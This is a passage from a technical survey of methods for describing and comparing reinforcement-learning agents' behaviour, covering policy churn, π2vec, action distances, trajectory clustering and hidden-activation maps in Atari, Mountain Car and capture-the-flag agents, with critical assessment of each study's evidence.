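Value-based agents can change their actions a great deal without any visible effect on their returns. Schaul and colleagues studied two such agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari video games. Apart from occasional random moves, each agent takes its greedy action, the one with the highest estimated return. W is therefore 1 in states where the greedy action has changed and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the fraction of states where it changed.

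One training update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues call this policy churn. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states. Over the ten million updates of a full run, an agent like DoubleDQN changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state.

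An agent can perform well throughout because many different policies have the same value. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies that match a given policy's expected return in every state its null space. This set is large when actions sometimes have no effect, such as while a character is falling, or when several routes lead to the same place, such as going up then left or left then up. The action distance between two policies in the same null space can be as high as its maximum of 1.

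Not all churn is switching between equivalent actions, though. When Schaul and colleagues gave R2D2 three copies of every action in Atari, the changes didn't concentrate among the copies. In Catch, a game small enough to calculate the exact value of every action, changes late in training did concentrate in states where the best actions were tied. These results are compatible because the copied actions are equivalent in every state, while the tied actions in Catch are equally good only in particular states. It remains unclear how much of the churn in Atari is harmless because it occurs in states with such ties.

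Churn can also affect which states the agent visits. DoubleDQN learned well in many games without any random moves after the opening phase of training, apparently because its changing greedy actions made it try different things. When Schaul and colleagues also made it act from a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the churn from its behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. The churn that an action measure detects is therefore sometimes a real difference in behaviour.

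Near-ties matter less if the researcher records more than the greedy action. Suppose an update changes the estimates for three actions from 5.00, 4.99 and 2 to 5.00, 5.01 and 2. The greedy action changes, so W is 1. If the researcher converts the estimates into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher estimates exponentially more weight, W is about 0.005. Using probabilities doesn't help with a doorway, where a small change in probability may matter a lot.

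### Predicting which states a policy would reach

Supervectors require new episodes from every policy, which is expensive on a real robot. *π2vec* (Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) instead predicts which states a policy would visit, using recordings made by other policies or people. It needs the actions the policy would choose for the recorded observations, but never runs the policy in the environment.

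π2vec starts with an image encoder, a network trained on other data that turns a camera image into a vector of features. For each policy, a second network learns the successor features of a state, which are the sum of the feature vectors the policy would meet from there on, with later ones discounted. Suppose one feature is 1 while the robot holds a gear and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy that grips the gear after two steps and keeps hold of it scores 0.9² / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1. One that takes five steps scores 5.9, and one that never grips it scores 0. The features in π2vec don't have such clear meanings, but the calculation is the same.

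The network can learn these sums without running the policy because each sum contains the next one. For a recorded step from state s to state s′, the successor features at s should equal the features of that step plus γ times the successor features at s′, if the policy chooses the action at s′. Training adjusts the network to make this equation hold as closely as possible across the recordings. Averaging the successor features over a fixed set of states gives one vector per policy. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) had already used successor features to measure how much policies differ in the long run.

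Scarpellini and colleagues compared π2vec with a vector that lists each policy's actions on the same fixed states. They used a linear model to predict returns from each description, for policies outside the model's training data. The table shows the regret, which is the gap in actual return between the best policy and the one predicted to be best, divided by the range of returns.

| Task | Actions | π2vec with the CLIP encoder | π2vec with the best encoder |
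|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking objects, real robot | 0.074 | 0.325 | 0.036 |
| Inserting a gear, real robot | 0.578 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Inserting a gear, simulated | 0.427 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Metaworld, simulated | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.153 |
| Kitchen, simulated | 0.221 | 0.317 | 0.070 |

π2vec beats the action vector most clearly on the real gear task, where the ranking predicted from actions correlated negatively with the true ranking (−0.545) and π2vec's correlated positively (0.618). Elsewhere the result depends on the encoder. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, did worse than the action vector in three of the five rows. For the first three rows, the last column reports whichever encoder did best, which favors π2vec. The comparison also uses only 12 or 18 policies per task, and the uncertainty ranges for stacking overlap widely. The stacking policies learned by imitating demonstrations,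 without any reward.

Scarpellini and colleagues also described six random and six trained policies for one Metaworld task. When the policies were described by their actions, the average distance between random policies was 0.39 times that between trained ones. With π2vec, the ratio was 0.03. It was still only 0.11 when π2vec used an untrained image encoder, so most of the improvement seems to come from following the consequences of actions rather than from the quality of the image features. Part of the problem may be how the action vector records choices. If two policies both choose uniformly at random, their action probabilities are identical and W is 0, but a single draw from each will usually differ.

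π2vec predicts which states a policy visits instead of observing them, so it depends on what the recordings cover. When Scarpellini and colleagues let each policy collect its own data in the simulated gear task, regret fell from 0.359 to 0.205 with TAP, an encoder trained to track points in videos, but hardly changed with CLIP.

### Limiting how much a policy changes

Action distance is easy to compute. Once a researcher has chosen the states, comparing another policy requires only its outputs on those states, without running new episodes or training an extra network. Training algorithms make such comparisons constantly, because a large update can ruin a working policy.

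A small distance between two policies' action distributions also limits how much their returns can differ. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this limit grows with the distance. The proof pairs the two policies' random choices so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − α at every step. They collect the same rewards until they first disagree. The lower bound on the probability that they agree for 200 steps is about 0.82 if α is 0.001, but 0.13 if α is 0.01. The guarantee is therefore useful for comparing a policy before and after a small update, but almost useless for comparing agents trained separately.

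Kanervisto and colleagues compared action and state measures as ways to limit how far each round of updates changes a policy. They built a grid with five possible moves per cell, of which one earns a reward, two send the agent back to the start and two do nothing. They removed PPO's usual restriction and stopped each round of updates once a chosen distance passed a threshold. After 50 repetitions, they judged the action measure best suited to the task. With a single Gaussian fitted to visited states, the agent improved slowly but reached the highest final score of the three, while with supervectors it learned fast and then declined. All three measures did better than no limit, but ordinary PPO, which made more updates per round, did better still. The state measures also required new episodes after every update, which Kanervisto and colleagues consider impractical.

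The action measure succeeded even though this grid was designed to resemble the doorway scenario, probably because the measure used the largest W in any collected state instead of the average. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) defines both versions. A complete change of action at one doorway barely changes an average over 500 states, but it raises the maximum to 1. The maximum rises just as much when the change has no effect, which is less of a problem for a safety limit than for a description of behaviour.

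Even the maximum covers only the states checked. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in PPO and two other algorithms that train a separate policy network. They note that an update can satisfy PPO's restriction on the current batch of states while violating it in others. To reduce churn, they penalize changes in the policy's output on a second batch of states, so their fix also relies on measuring actions. The penalty improved PPO's returns in most of the simulated control tasks they tried. With networks four times the usual width, the average return of a simulated four-legged robot rose from about 3,013 to 4,917.

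Action distance also doesn't show which direction a policy has moved in. *CriticHack* (2026) measures how far robot policies trained on different reward signals have moved from a shared starting policy. Its evaluation episodes already contained the final policies' outputs, so this only required running the starting network on the same inputs. Some of the policies ended up almost equally far from the start but performed differently on the task.

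## What can be learned from recorded trajectories without opening the network?

Trajectories keep observations and actions in order, so a researcher can use them to split an episode into phases such as a run-up and a climb. Policy supervectors and action distances don't allow this. To find such behaviours, the researcher has to decide when two stretches of recording show the same behaviour. The simplest method compares the recorded states directly. Other methods describe each step with a few hand-chosen features, or train a new network to compress the recordings.

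### Comparing sequences of states

Two episodes can contain the same manoeuvre at different times. Suppose one agent's position runs 0, 0, 1, 2 and another's runs 0, 1, 2, 2. A step-by-step comparison finds a difference of 1 at the second and third steps, 2 in total. Dynamic time warping instead pairs both zeros in the first sequence with the single zero in the second, and the final 2 with both 2s, so the distance is 0. It finds the cheapest matching with the rule

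D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

where d is the distance between two states and D(i, j) is the cost of matching the first i steps of one sequence with the first j steps of the other.

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares time warping with Euclidean distance on records of repeated public good games, in which players decide each round how much to contribute to a shared fund. Time warping grouped together players who switched abruptly from high to low contributions, even though they switched in different rounds. Euclidean distance did not capture this similarity because it compares players round by round. With time warping, the choice of clustering algorithm made little difference. But time warping also hides differences in timing when those differences matter. For example, it could give a distance of 0 between a driver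 who brakes after one second and a driver who brakes after three.

*Learning from the Test* trains a second agent on recordings of a trained agent, then searches for starting positions from which the second agent earns a higher return than the first. It uses time warping to group only the first agent's episodes from those positions. It stops merging groups at a threshold set as a fraction of the distance at which the last two groups would merge. The table gives averages over five runs.

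| Task | Starting positions found | Groups at threshold 0.10 | Groups at 0.20 | Groups at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 105.6 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Mountain Car | 3,752.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 5,450.0 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,738.8 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543.2 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

At the lowest threshold, almost every Walker2D episode forms its own group, so the clustering simplifies little. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 removes 91% of the groups. The number stays nearly the same only in Mountain Car, which suggests that the three or four groups there reflect the episodes more than the choice of threshold. Because the threshold is relative to the last merge, a single very unusual episode can cause unrelated groups to merge. The counts also cover only episodes from starting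 positions where another agent did better, so they don't describe everything the agent does.

### Features chosen by hand

A researcher who knows the task can replace the raw states with a few relevant measures. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used measures from the study of animals. Their agents forage on a grid of 96 by 96 cells but see only the 9 by 11 cells around them. They have to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The researchers measured how far an agent moved and how sharply it turned over a window of seven steps. Clustering these two measures gave short-range, mid-range and long-range movement states. Agents were often in the short-range state near food and in the mid-range state when predators were present.

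The researchers also used regression to study which feeding grounds the agents returned to. The agents preferred places that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. With 7,978 observations, even weak preferences can be statistically significant. The log-likelihood that Simmons-Edler and colleagues report implies that the regression assigned a typical probability of 0.53 to what the agent actually did, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The features therefore capture real tendencies but leave most of the choice unexplained. An ordinary log would also lack one of these features, the agent's error in estimating its own position at each place. The researchers could measure this error only because they had trained the network to output a position estimate.

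Simple statistics can show differences in behavior that returns mostly do not. Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel further and make tools much more often, a change only partly visible in the reward curve. Agents that could see only ahead of them often searched in denser, more local patterns than agents that could see all around, but their final rewards did not show this difference.

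Features can also describe the order of events. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) record battles in the strategy game StarCraft II as lists of true-or-false features. Some features describe conditions, such as the size of the forces, and others describe actions, such as how a group of units moves relative to the enemy. For each condition, they add up γᵗ over the time steps t at which the feature is true. With γ = 0.9, a feature that is true at steps 0 and 1 scores 1.9, while one that is true at steps 10 and 11 scores 0.66. For each ordered pair of action features, they average a quantity that shrinks as the gap between the two grows, so "retreat, then attack" gets a different score from "attack, then retreat".

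These scores give every episode a vector of the same length. Sequeira and colleagues cluster the vectors and choose the number of clusters that best separates the groups relative to the spread within them. This avoids setting a threshold by hand, although well-separated clusters may still mean little to a person. They then search for formulas that describe each cluster in temporal logic, a language for statements about time. For example, G(under fire ⇒ F(retreat)) means that whenever the units are under fire, they retreat at that moment or later. Anyone can check such a formula against a new episode. The researchers chose their mixture of scores because it gave more meaningful clusters in preliminary experiments, so the results partly reflect their idea of what a strategy looks like.

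Like the features, the labels can cause problems. In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) studied an agent that collects fuel on an eight-by-eight grid while an adversary chases it. They calculated 132 features per step, mostly positions, distances and comparisons of distances, and labelled each step with the next milestone the agent reached. Getting caught therefore counted as a "strategy", a word they acknowledge using loosely. An agent that happens to cross a fuel cell on its way to the goal is labelled as seeking fuel.

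They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict the label during successful episodes. Its accuracy was 78.36%, but its balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, was only 43.62%. A second tree predicted from the starting position whether an episode would succeed, with 86.92% accuracy and 65.86% balanced accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The trees thus predict common cases much better than rare ones, which may matter more in a safety analysis.

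### Grouping states by action, value and dynamics

A decision tree can also do the grouping itself. Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TripleTree*, start with all recorded states in one group and repeatedly split a group by comparing one state variable with a threshold, such as whether the speed is below 0.02. A good split leaves groups in which the states resemble each other in three ways: the agent takes similar actions, collects similar rewards afterwards (the value), and sees its situation change in a similar way from one step to the next (the dynamics). Weights determine how much each kind of similarity counts:

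score of a split = w₁ × action variation removed + w₂ × value variation removed + w₃ × dynamics variation removed

Each variation is a share of the total variation in the recordings. Suppose one split removes 80% of the variation in actions, 10% in value and 30% in dynamics, while another removes 20%, 70% and 60%. With equal weights of one third, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.5. If only actions count, the first scores higher, at 0.8 against 0.2. How the same recordings are grouped therefore depends on the purpose, which the weights make explicit.

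The finished tree also lists how often the agent moves from each group to each other group and how long it usually stays in a group before moving. Readers can use this to trace likely routes through an episode, which they can't do with a list of rules for single actions.

Bewley and Lawry tested the method on a vehicle that drives along a straight road with a wall at each end. They recorded 10,000 steps from each of four agents with different rewards, and grew trees with up to 200 groups. Trees built to predict only actions, value or dynamics always predicted that quantity best. Trees that weighted all three equally came close for actions and dynamics once they were large enough, but fell further behind for value. This is an easy test, with only two state variables and two actions, and equal weighting might lose more accuracy on a larger task.

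### Learned codes for stretches of behaviour

When nobody knows which features matter, a new network can learn a description from the recordings. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Cut the recordings into sequences of up to 50 or 60 pairs of states and actions.
2. Pass each sequence through an encoder, which produces one vector per step from that step and those before it.
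3. Replace each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 16 or 128 vectors. Each step now has a discrete code.
4. Train the encoder, the codebook and a decoder together so that the decoder can predict the following states from the codes.
5. Build a graph with one node per code. Link two codes according to how often one follows the other and how far apart their vectors are.
6. Cut the graph into groups of strongly linked codes, using a method called spectral clustering. Each group counts as one behaviour.

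The fifth step exists because small differences in a sequence can give the same behaviour several codes. Transition counts alone could also merge two different behaviours that often follow each other. The link between codes i and j is

wᵢⱼ = transition frequency + λ × (distance between the codes)²

As printed, the second term favors dissimilar codes, although Rishav and colleagues say it groups similar ones together. With λ = 0.4, it adds 0.004 for two codes 0.1 apart and 1.6 for two codes 2 apart, while the transition frequency can add at most 1. Either the formula contains a misprint or the method links dissimilar codes most strongly.

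To attribute an action to a behaviour, the researchers train one policy on all the recordings and a separate imitation model on the segments of each behaviour. They then compare the policy's action in a given state with each model's prediction and choose the behaviour whose model comes closest. If the policy outputs 0.8, the running model predicts 0.7 and the braking model predicts −0.2, the method attributes the action to running. It always chooses a behaviour, even if the closest prediction is a poor match or two models predict almost the same action. A match shows that the action resembles a behaviour in the data, but not that the policy learned the action from that behaviour.

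The method found 10 behaviours in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, 10 in the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and 12 in a small grid with lava and two goals. Some are easy to recognise, such as "filling oxygen" and "crossing lava". Others have names like "exploration variety", which three of the Seaquest behaviours share. Rishav and colleagues say there are many exploration behaviours because the recorded agents had reached at most a third of the best performance.

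Measurements support very little of this. On the lava grid, prediction error was nearly the same for all four codebook sizes the researchers tried, while larger codebooks left more codes unused. These tests concern the compression and don't show whether the behaviours are meaningful. The researchers named the groups by watching the segments, and they admit that they could not always tell what a group represented. They also chose λ to make the groups readable, so the readability of many groups is not independent evidence for the method. They claim high accuracy for the attributions but give examples instead of a figure, and they don't compare the method with a simpler one, such as clustering the states directly.

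*Divergent Paths* assigns discrete codes to the steps of language-model agents and tests the codes externally by using them to predict whether an attempt will succeed. But it clusters the steps separately for each task, with one extra code for steps that fit no cluster. A code from one task therefore has no counterpart in another, so the codes can't show whether an agent behaves the same way across tasks.

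### Codes for a group and for each of its members

With several agents, a behaviour can belong to one agent or to the group. The Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), developed by Omidshafiei and colleagues, learns a vector for each. An encoder reads the trajectory of all agents and produces a joint code for the group and an individual code for each agent. A decoder then receives the current state and one agent's individual code, and has to predict that agent's action. Training maximises

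accuracy of the predicted actions − β × (individual mismatch + joint mismatch)

The individual mismatch is the KL divergence between an individual code read from the trajectory and the one expected from the joint code. This term makes the joint code summarise what the agents do together. The joint mismatch keeps the joint codes close to a mixture of Gaussians, which encourages clusters to form. MOHBA uses neither rewards nor the agents' networks.

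The first test was the hill-climbing task, in which three agents earn reward by moving to any of three hills. The researchers trained the agents 50 times and saved 25,000 trajectories from all stages of training. One joint cluster contains early episodes in which the agents had not yet settled on a hill. In another, all three agents go to the top-left hill, and in a third, agents 0 and 2 go to the bottom-left hill while agent 1 goes to the right. The individual codes form three main clusters per agent, one for each hill it may prefer. They also show that in the two runs with similar returns but different paths, agent 1 behaved the same way and only the other two agents differed.

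In the second task, which requires coordination, two agents each choose between regions A and B, and both earn reward unless both choose B. Each agent learned to use both regions, so combining the individual behaviours would give four joint behaviours. MOHBA found only the three that earn reward, AA, AB and BA. In one training run, the joint code kept switching between two clusters, and the individual codes showed that agent 1 was changing its behaviour while agent 0 kept to one.

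Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two other models. One was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained to predict the next action. They used its final hidden state to describe each trajectory. The other was a "flat" version of MOHBA with a joint code but no individual codes. Lower values are better for both measures in the table.

| Model | Hill-climbing: action-prediction loss | Hill-climbing: within-cluster distance | Coordination: action-prediction loss | Coordination: within-cluster distance |
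|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Flat version | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

The researchers trained the LSTM in the first row on the recorded trajectories, so its hidden state belongs to a model of the agents rather than to the agents themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the agents' own activations would have given better or worse clusters.

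The within-cluster distance is the average distance between the trajectories in a cluster and their mean. Any method that groups trajectories with similar paths does well on this measure, whether or not the agents took those paths for similar reasons. Running k-means directly on the trajectories would probably do very well, because k-means minimises almost the same quantity, but the table doesn't include that comparison. The flat version nearly matches MOHBA on this measure, so the individual codes improve the prediction of actions much more than they improve the grouping of episodes.

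In another test, the researchers divided the hill-climbing episodes into five equal classes by how far apart the agents ended up. A small network given only the joint code identified the right class 54.27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For classes based on the agents' total return, it reached 60.98%, even though MOHBA was never given reward data. The joint code therefore contains some, but far from all, of the information about both quantities.

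MOHBA's most independent test used hide-and-seek agents trained by another team, OpenAI, which had published versions from different stages of training with human descriptions of what they do. Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from each of four versions, labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense", and mixed them before training MOHBA. The resulting clusters matched the labels well, both for the group and for single agents. "Running and chasing" stood out most clearly among the seekers. "Ramp defense" lay slightly closer to "fort building" than to "ramp use", although it had emerged after "ramp use" in training, possibly because the hiders are hard to reach in both "ramp defense" and "fort building".

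The evidence for this match is a plot of the codes coloured by label, without a score for how well the codes and labels agree. The labels apply to versions of the agents rather than single episodes, so MOHBA may have separated the four versions partly by differences that the labels don't mention. Still, it recovered a distinction that other people had drawn, which is stronger evidence than names given to clusters after they were found.

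### What trajectories leave out

These methods work on almost any agent, which is their main advantage. The driving agents in Bewley and Lawry's test had no neural network, and Sequeira and colleagues applied their method to a handwritten policy as well as a trained one. Many of the units, such as a rule about speed or a preference for recently visited places, are also easy to understand without knowledge of neural networks.

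Much of that readability comes from the input. Bewley and Lawry assume that every state variable has a simple meaning, such as a physical quantity, because a threshold on a single pixel would explain nothing. MOHBA's hide-and-seek test used 100 numbers per agent describing positions, velocities and objects. The method of Rishav and colleagues accepts images, but its decoder must then predict future images, so a large moving background can matter more than a small oxygen gauge. Predicting actions, as MOHBA does, puts less pressure on the codes to keep such details, but it may also make them miss differences that affect what happens next without changing what the agent does.

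None of these methods can show why the agent acts as it does, because networks with identical logs can rely on different features, as Gross and colleagues found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found an internal difference that barely showed in movement patterns. They normally trained their agents to predict their own position as well as to earn reward. When they removed the prediction goal, the agents' movement patterns changed little, but a linear decoder could no longer recover the agents' position from their recurrent state better than chance. These agents also did worse in large arenas, and the researchers found a likely explanation only by examining the network.

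## What do hidden activations reveal about one agent's behaviour?

Trajectory methods group moments by what happened around the agent. Hidden activations offer a different grouping, in which two moments lie close together if the agent's own network responds to them in a similar way. Most studies of this kind follow the same procedure:

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes.
2. At every step, store the activations of one layer together with the frame or state.
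3. Reduce the activation vectors to fewer dimensions.
4. Cluster the shorter vectors, or plot them in two dimensions and mark groups by eye.
5. Look up the frames or states in each group and work out what they have in common.

The last step uses the observations again to interpret the groups, because clustering doesn't label them. The choice of layer also matters, and many studies simply use the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the output.

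### Maps of Atari agents

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) is an early full example of using hidden activations to study an agent's behaviour. It examines the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a value-based agent that learns Atari games from screen images. For each of three games, Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, the researchers recorded 512 activations at each of 120,000 moments. They reduced each set of activations to 50 numbers with PCA, then used t-SNE to place every moment on a two-dimensional map. Clicking on a point displayed the game frame and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the network's estimates.

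The researchers coloured the points on the map to find out what those in each region had in common. Some colours came from quantities that any DQN produces, such as its value estimate (the predicted return). Others required a program, written for each game, to extract features from the frames.

| Game | Hand-made features |
|---|---|
| Breakout | positions of paddle and ball, direction of the ball, missing bricks, whether there is a tunnel through the bricks |
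| Seaquest | position and vertical direction of the submarine, oxygen, enemies, divers to collect, divers on board, lives |
| Pacman | position and direction, bricks left, distance to the nearest ghost, lives, whether the ghosts are vulnerable, whether the bonus box is visible |

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel at one side, so the ball gets above the wall and destroys bricks from there. Three groups on the map contain moments when the agent is digging a tunnel on the left, and these groups differ in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent enters these groups, it stays in them until the tunnel is open, and then always leaves through the same small area of the map. Zahavy and colleagues interpret this as an option, a sub-behaviour that lasts many steps and has its own conditions for starting and stopping. In Seaquest,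 they found a refuelling option that starts in one of two areas, depending on how much oxygen is left when the submarine picks up a diver, and always ends in the same area.

The rules of the game could explain part of this pattern. Destroyed bricks don't reappear while a screen lasts, so even an agent that opened a tunnel by accident would move from the "no tunnel" region to the "tunnel" region once and not return. The map shows that the network distinguishes the two phases, but not that the agent pursues the tunnel as a goal.

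The maps also helped find faults. DQN receives several recent frames at once, and at the start of an episode the missing ones are filled with zeros. These opening moments formed isolated regions with wrong value estimates, which suggests that the zeros cause the errors. In Seaquest, the value estimate didn't rise when a diver was on board, and saliency maps suggested that the agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies. Other findings didn't require activations. A log of positions would have shown that the submarine never visits the bottom of the screen, or that the Pacman agent collects the four bonus bricks in a fixed order.

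Zahavy and colleagues did not make the same maps from the raw frames, so it is unclear how much of the grouping comes from the network. One of their Breakout groups suggests that the network contributes something. A bug sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is fully open, and these moments formed their own group, with the same high value estimates as the other tunnel groups. But a ball above a nearly intact wall also looks unusual, so the raw frames might have produced the same group.

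Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) make this objection more generally in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. The scenes in these Atari games are fixed, so moments with the same meaning in the game usually look the same too. They therefore used Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels, so that similar situations can look different. They trained an agent with PPO on the Procgen game CoinRun and mapped nearly 25,000 moments with t-SNE. The points spread across the map without forming clear clusters.

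They then added a module that learns alongside the policy. One part maps the network's features to two dimensions, another assigns each point to the nearest of several learned centres, and the policy receives the number of that centre as an extra input. With this module, clear clusters appeared. Fifteen paid evaluators watched clips sorted by cluster and rated three statements about how interpretable the clusters were. All three statements had average ratings above 4 out of 5 for Jumper and Ninja, but only one did for Fruitbot.

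Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal conclude that reinforcement learning has an inherent capacity to group situations by meaning. Their evidence that this capacity is inherent is weak, because the module's training objective favours dense clusters and, as they note, also makes the policy's own features denser. The map of the ordinary PPO agent is more direct evidence of what training produces without that objective, although t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist.

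### Clustering the Atari maps automatically

Marking groups by eye is slow and hard to repeat. An extended version of *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) automates this step and uses a small grid to explain why activations might help. An agent walks to a ball and returns by an overlapping route. Its state consists of its coordinates, x and y, and a number b that changes from 0 to 1 when it reaches the ball. Clustering by position mixes the two journeys, so the paper moves every state of the return journey from (x, y) to (2L − x, y), where L is the width of the grid. If L is 10, the cell (3, 4) stays at (3, 4) on the way out but becomes (17, 4) on the way back. Clustering then separates the journeys.

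Zahavy and colleagues designed this transformation by hand and argue that a DQN learns a comparable one by itself. But the observation already contained b, and multiplying b by 14 before clustering would have put the same distance between the two visits to (3, 4), so the example also illustrates the scaling problem.

For the Atari agents, they clustered three numbers per moment: the two map coordinates and the value estimate. They modified k-means to keep neighbouring time steps together. Instead of comparing only the current point xₜ with each centre μ, the algorithm chooses the centre with the smallest total

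Σⱼ ‖xₜ₊ⱼ − μ‖², for j from −w to w

so a single odd moment in the middle of a long phase usually stays with its neighbours. The researchers tried different numbers of clusters and window sizes w, and selected a combination that did well on four criteria, including how tight the clusters were and how predictably the agent moved between them. None of 10,000 random groupings scored better. This is a low bar, because consecutive moments in a game resemble each other on almost any signal, and clusters of raw frames would probably have passed it too. The resulting diagrams have few arrows between clusters, but this is partly because the method drops transitions with a probability below 0.1.

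A more practical test used the clusters as a warning system. The researchers fitted the model to 100 episodes, then estimated separately how the agent moved between clusters in the best and the worst of them. In 60 new episodes, they raised an alarm as soon as the agent's movement between clusters looked more like that of the worst episodes. Episodes without an alarm scored higher on average than the full set of test episodes, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. Nobody took over from the agent after an alarm, so these figures measure how well the clusters predict poor episodes, not an improvement in play. The clustering also used the agent's value estimate, and the researchers did not test whether a fall in that estimate alone would have worked as well.

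### Finding poor decisions in Mountain Car

Mountain Car makes activation clusters easier to check because its whole state, position and velocity, fits on a two-dimensional plot. Remman and Lekkas gave their agent 100 points for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, so a higher return means a faster climb. They trained the policy for 100,000 steps with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions, and kept the best saved version. They ran it from 100 starting states, spread evenly over positions and velocities, and calculated its 64 activations at every step.

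Remman and Lekkas reduced the activations to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, then grouped them with TRACLUS, an algorithm designed for paths such as hurricane tracks. TRACLUS cuts each path into line segments and measures the distance between segments by their separation and the angle between them. Segments with enough neighbours within a distance ε form the core of a cluster, and segments close to a core join it. The rest count as noise. Many segments were noise, so Remman and Lekkas assigned each of them to the cluster with the closest segments.

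The researchers' judgement also affected the result at earlier steps. They set the 99.9% threshold for retained variance by trial and error, and chose PaCMAP's main setting by checking which two-dimensional plot separated the data most clearly. They consider the 42 clusters from the reduced activations more meaningful than the 17 from the raw ones. But smaller clusters tend to be more uniform whatever the method, and the researchers did not test whether a smaller ε on the raw activations would have worked as well.

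They used the clusters to examine states in which the car has almost enough energy to reach the goal directly. Two episodes stood out:

- From position −0.35 and velocity 0.028, the agent first pushed right, in a cluster that the researchers interpret as a direct climb. It then turned back to gather speed on the left slope. Forcing it to push fully left on the first step raised the return from 17 to 22.
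- From rest at −0.7, the agent started in a cluster where it switches the direction of its push. Forcing it to push fully right for the first three steps raised the return from 37 to 41.

The car therefore arrived five steps sooner in the first case and four in the second. Each result comes from a single episode, and the paper gives no results for the same corrections from other starting states.

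The paper doesn't cluster position and velocity directly, but the equations of motion suggest what such a test might find. From the first starting state, which has a velocity of 0.028, a car that pushes right at full power stalls near position 0.27 and rolls back. With a starting velocity of 0.029, it gets over the hill. Clustering single states would put these two starts together because they are almost identical, but clustering whole paths through position and velocity would probably separate them, since only one path leads to the goal.

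The mixture of behaviours in the raw-activation clusters was also visible without activations. Sorting the steps by the direction the car rolls and the direction it pushes would produce four groups with no such mixture. The researchers accept that domain knowledge alone could have revealed the poor decisions in such a simple task. Their clusters led them to real mistakes, but a plot of the car's paths might have done the same with much less work.

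### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues studied a much more complex agent in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), which appeared in *Science* in 2019. Their agents play capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent sees only the screen from its own viewpoint. It has two recurrent networks, one updated at every step and the other less often, and the researchers analysed the states of both.

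They first used probes, starting with 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent holds the flag. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. For each of the 200 features this produced, they trained a linear probe on 4.5 million moments and tested it on separate episodes. A probe's score was the chance that it gave a higher output for a randomly chosen "yes" moment than for a randomly chosen "no" moment, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags are lying away from their bases scored 91% on this agent, compared with 70% on a simpler agent trained by playing against itself.

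The researchers also probed an untrained network as a control, because even random weights pass on some of the information in their input. During training, facts about the agent's own base became readable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about teammates and tagging opponents. Finding out whether the agent uses any of these facts would require an intervention.

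A t-SNE map of the recurrent states formed clusters that matched combinations of flag status, room type and whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game after being tagged. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) take this as a sign that the agent represents similar situations similarly. But the screen displays the flag status, and in the indoor maps the bases are red and blue, corridors yellow and empty rooms grey, so some of these clusters might also appear in a t-SNE map of the images. The simpler agent provides partial evidence against this explanation, because it played the same game but its map was much less clearly organised, so training must affect the grouping.

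Some facts could be read from a single unit. For each fact, the researchers looked for the unit and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no" over 100 episodes, and counted the unit as selective if this rule was right more than 97% of the time. The main agent had four such units, including one that was active when a teammate held the flag, and the simpler agent had two. For rare events, 97% is easy to reach, because if something is true only 2% of the time, always answering "no" is right 98% of the time.

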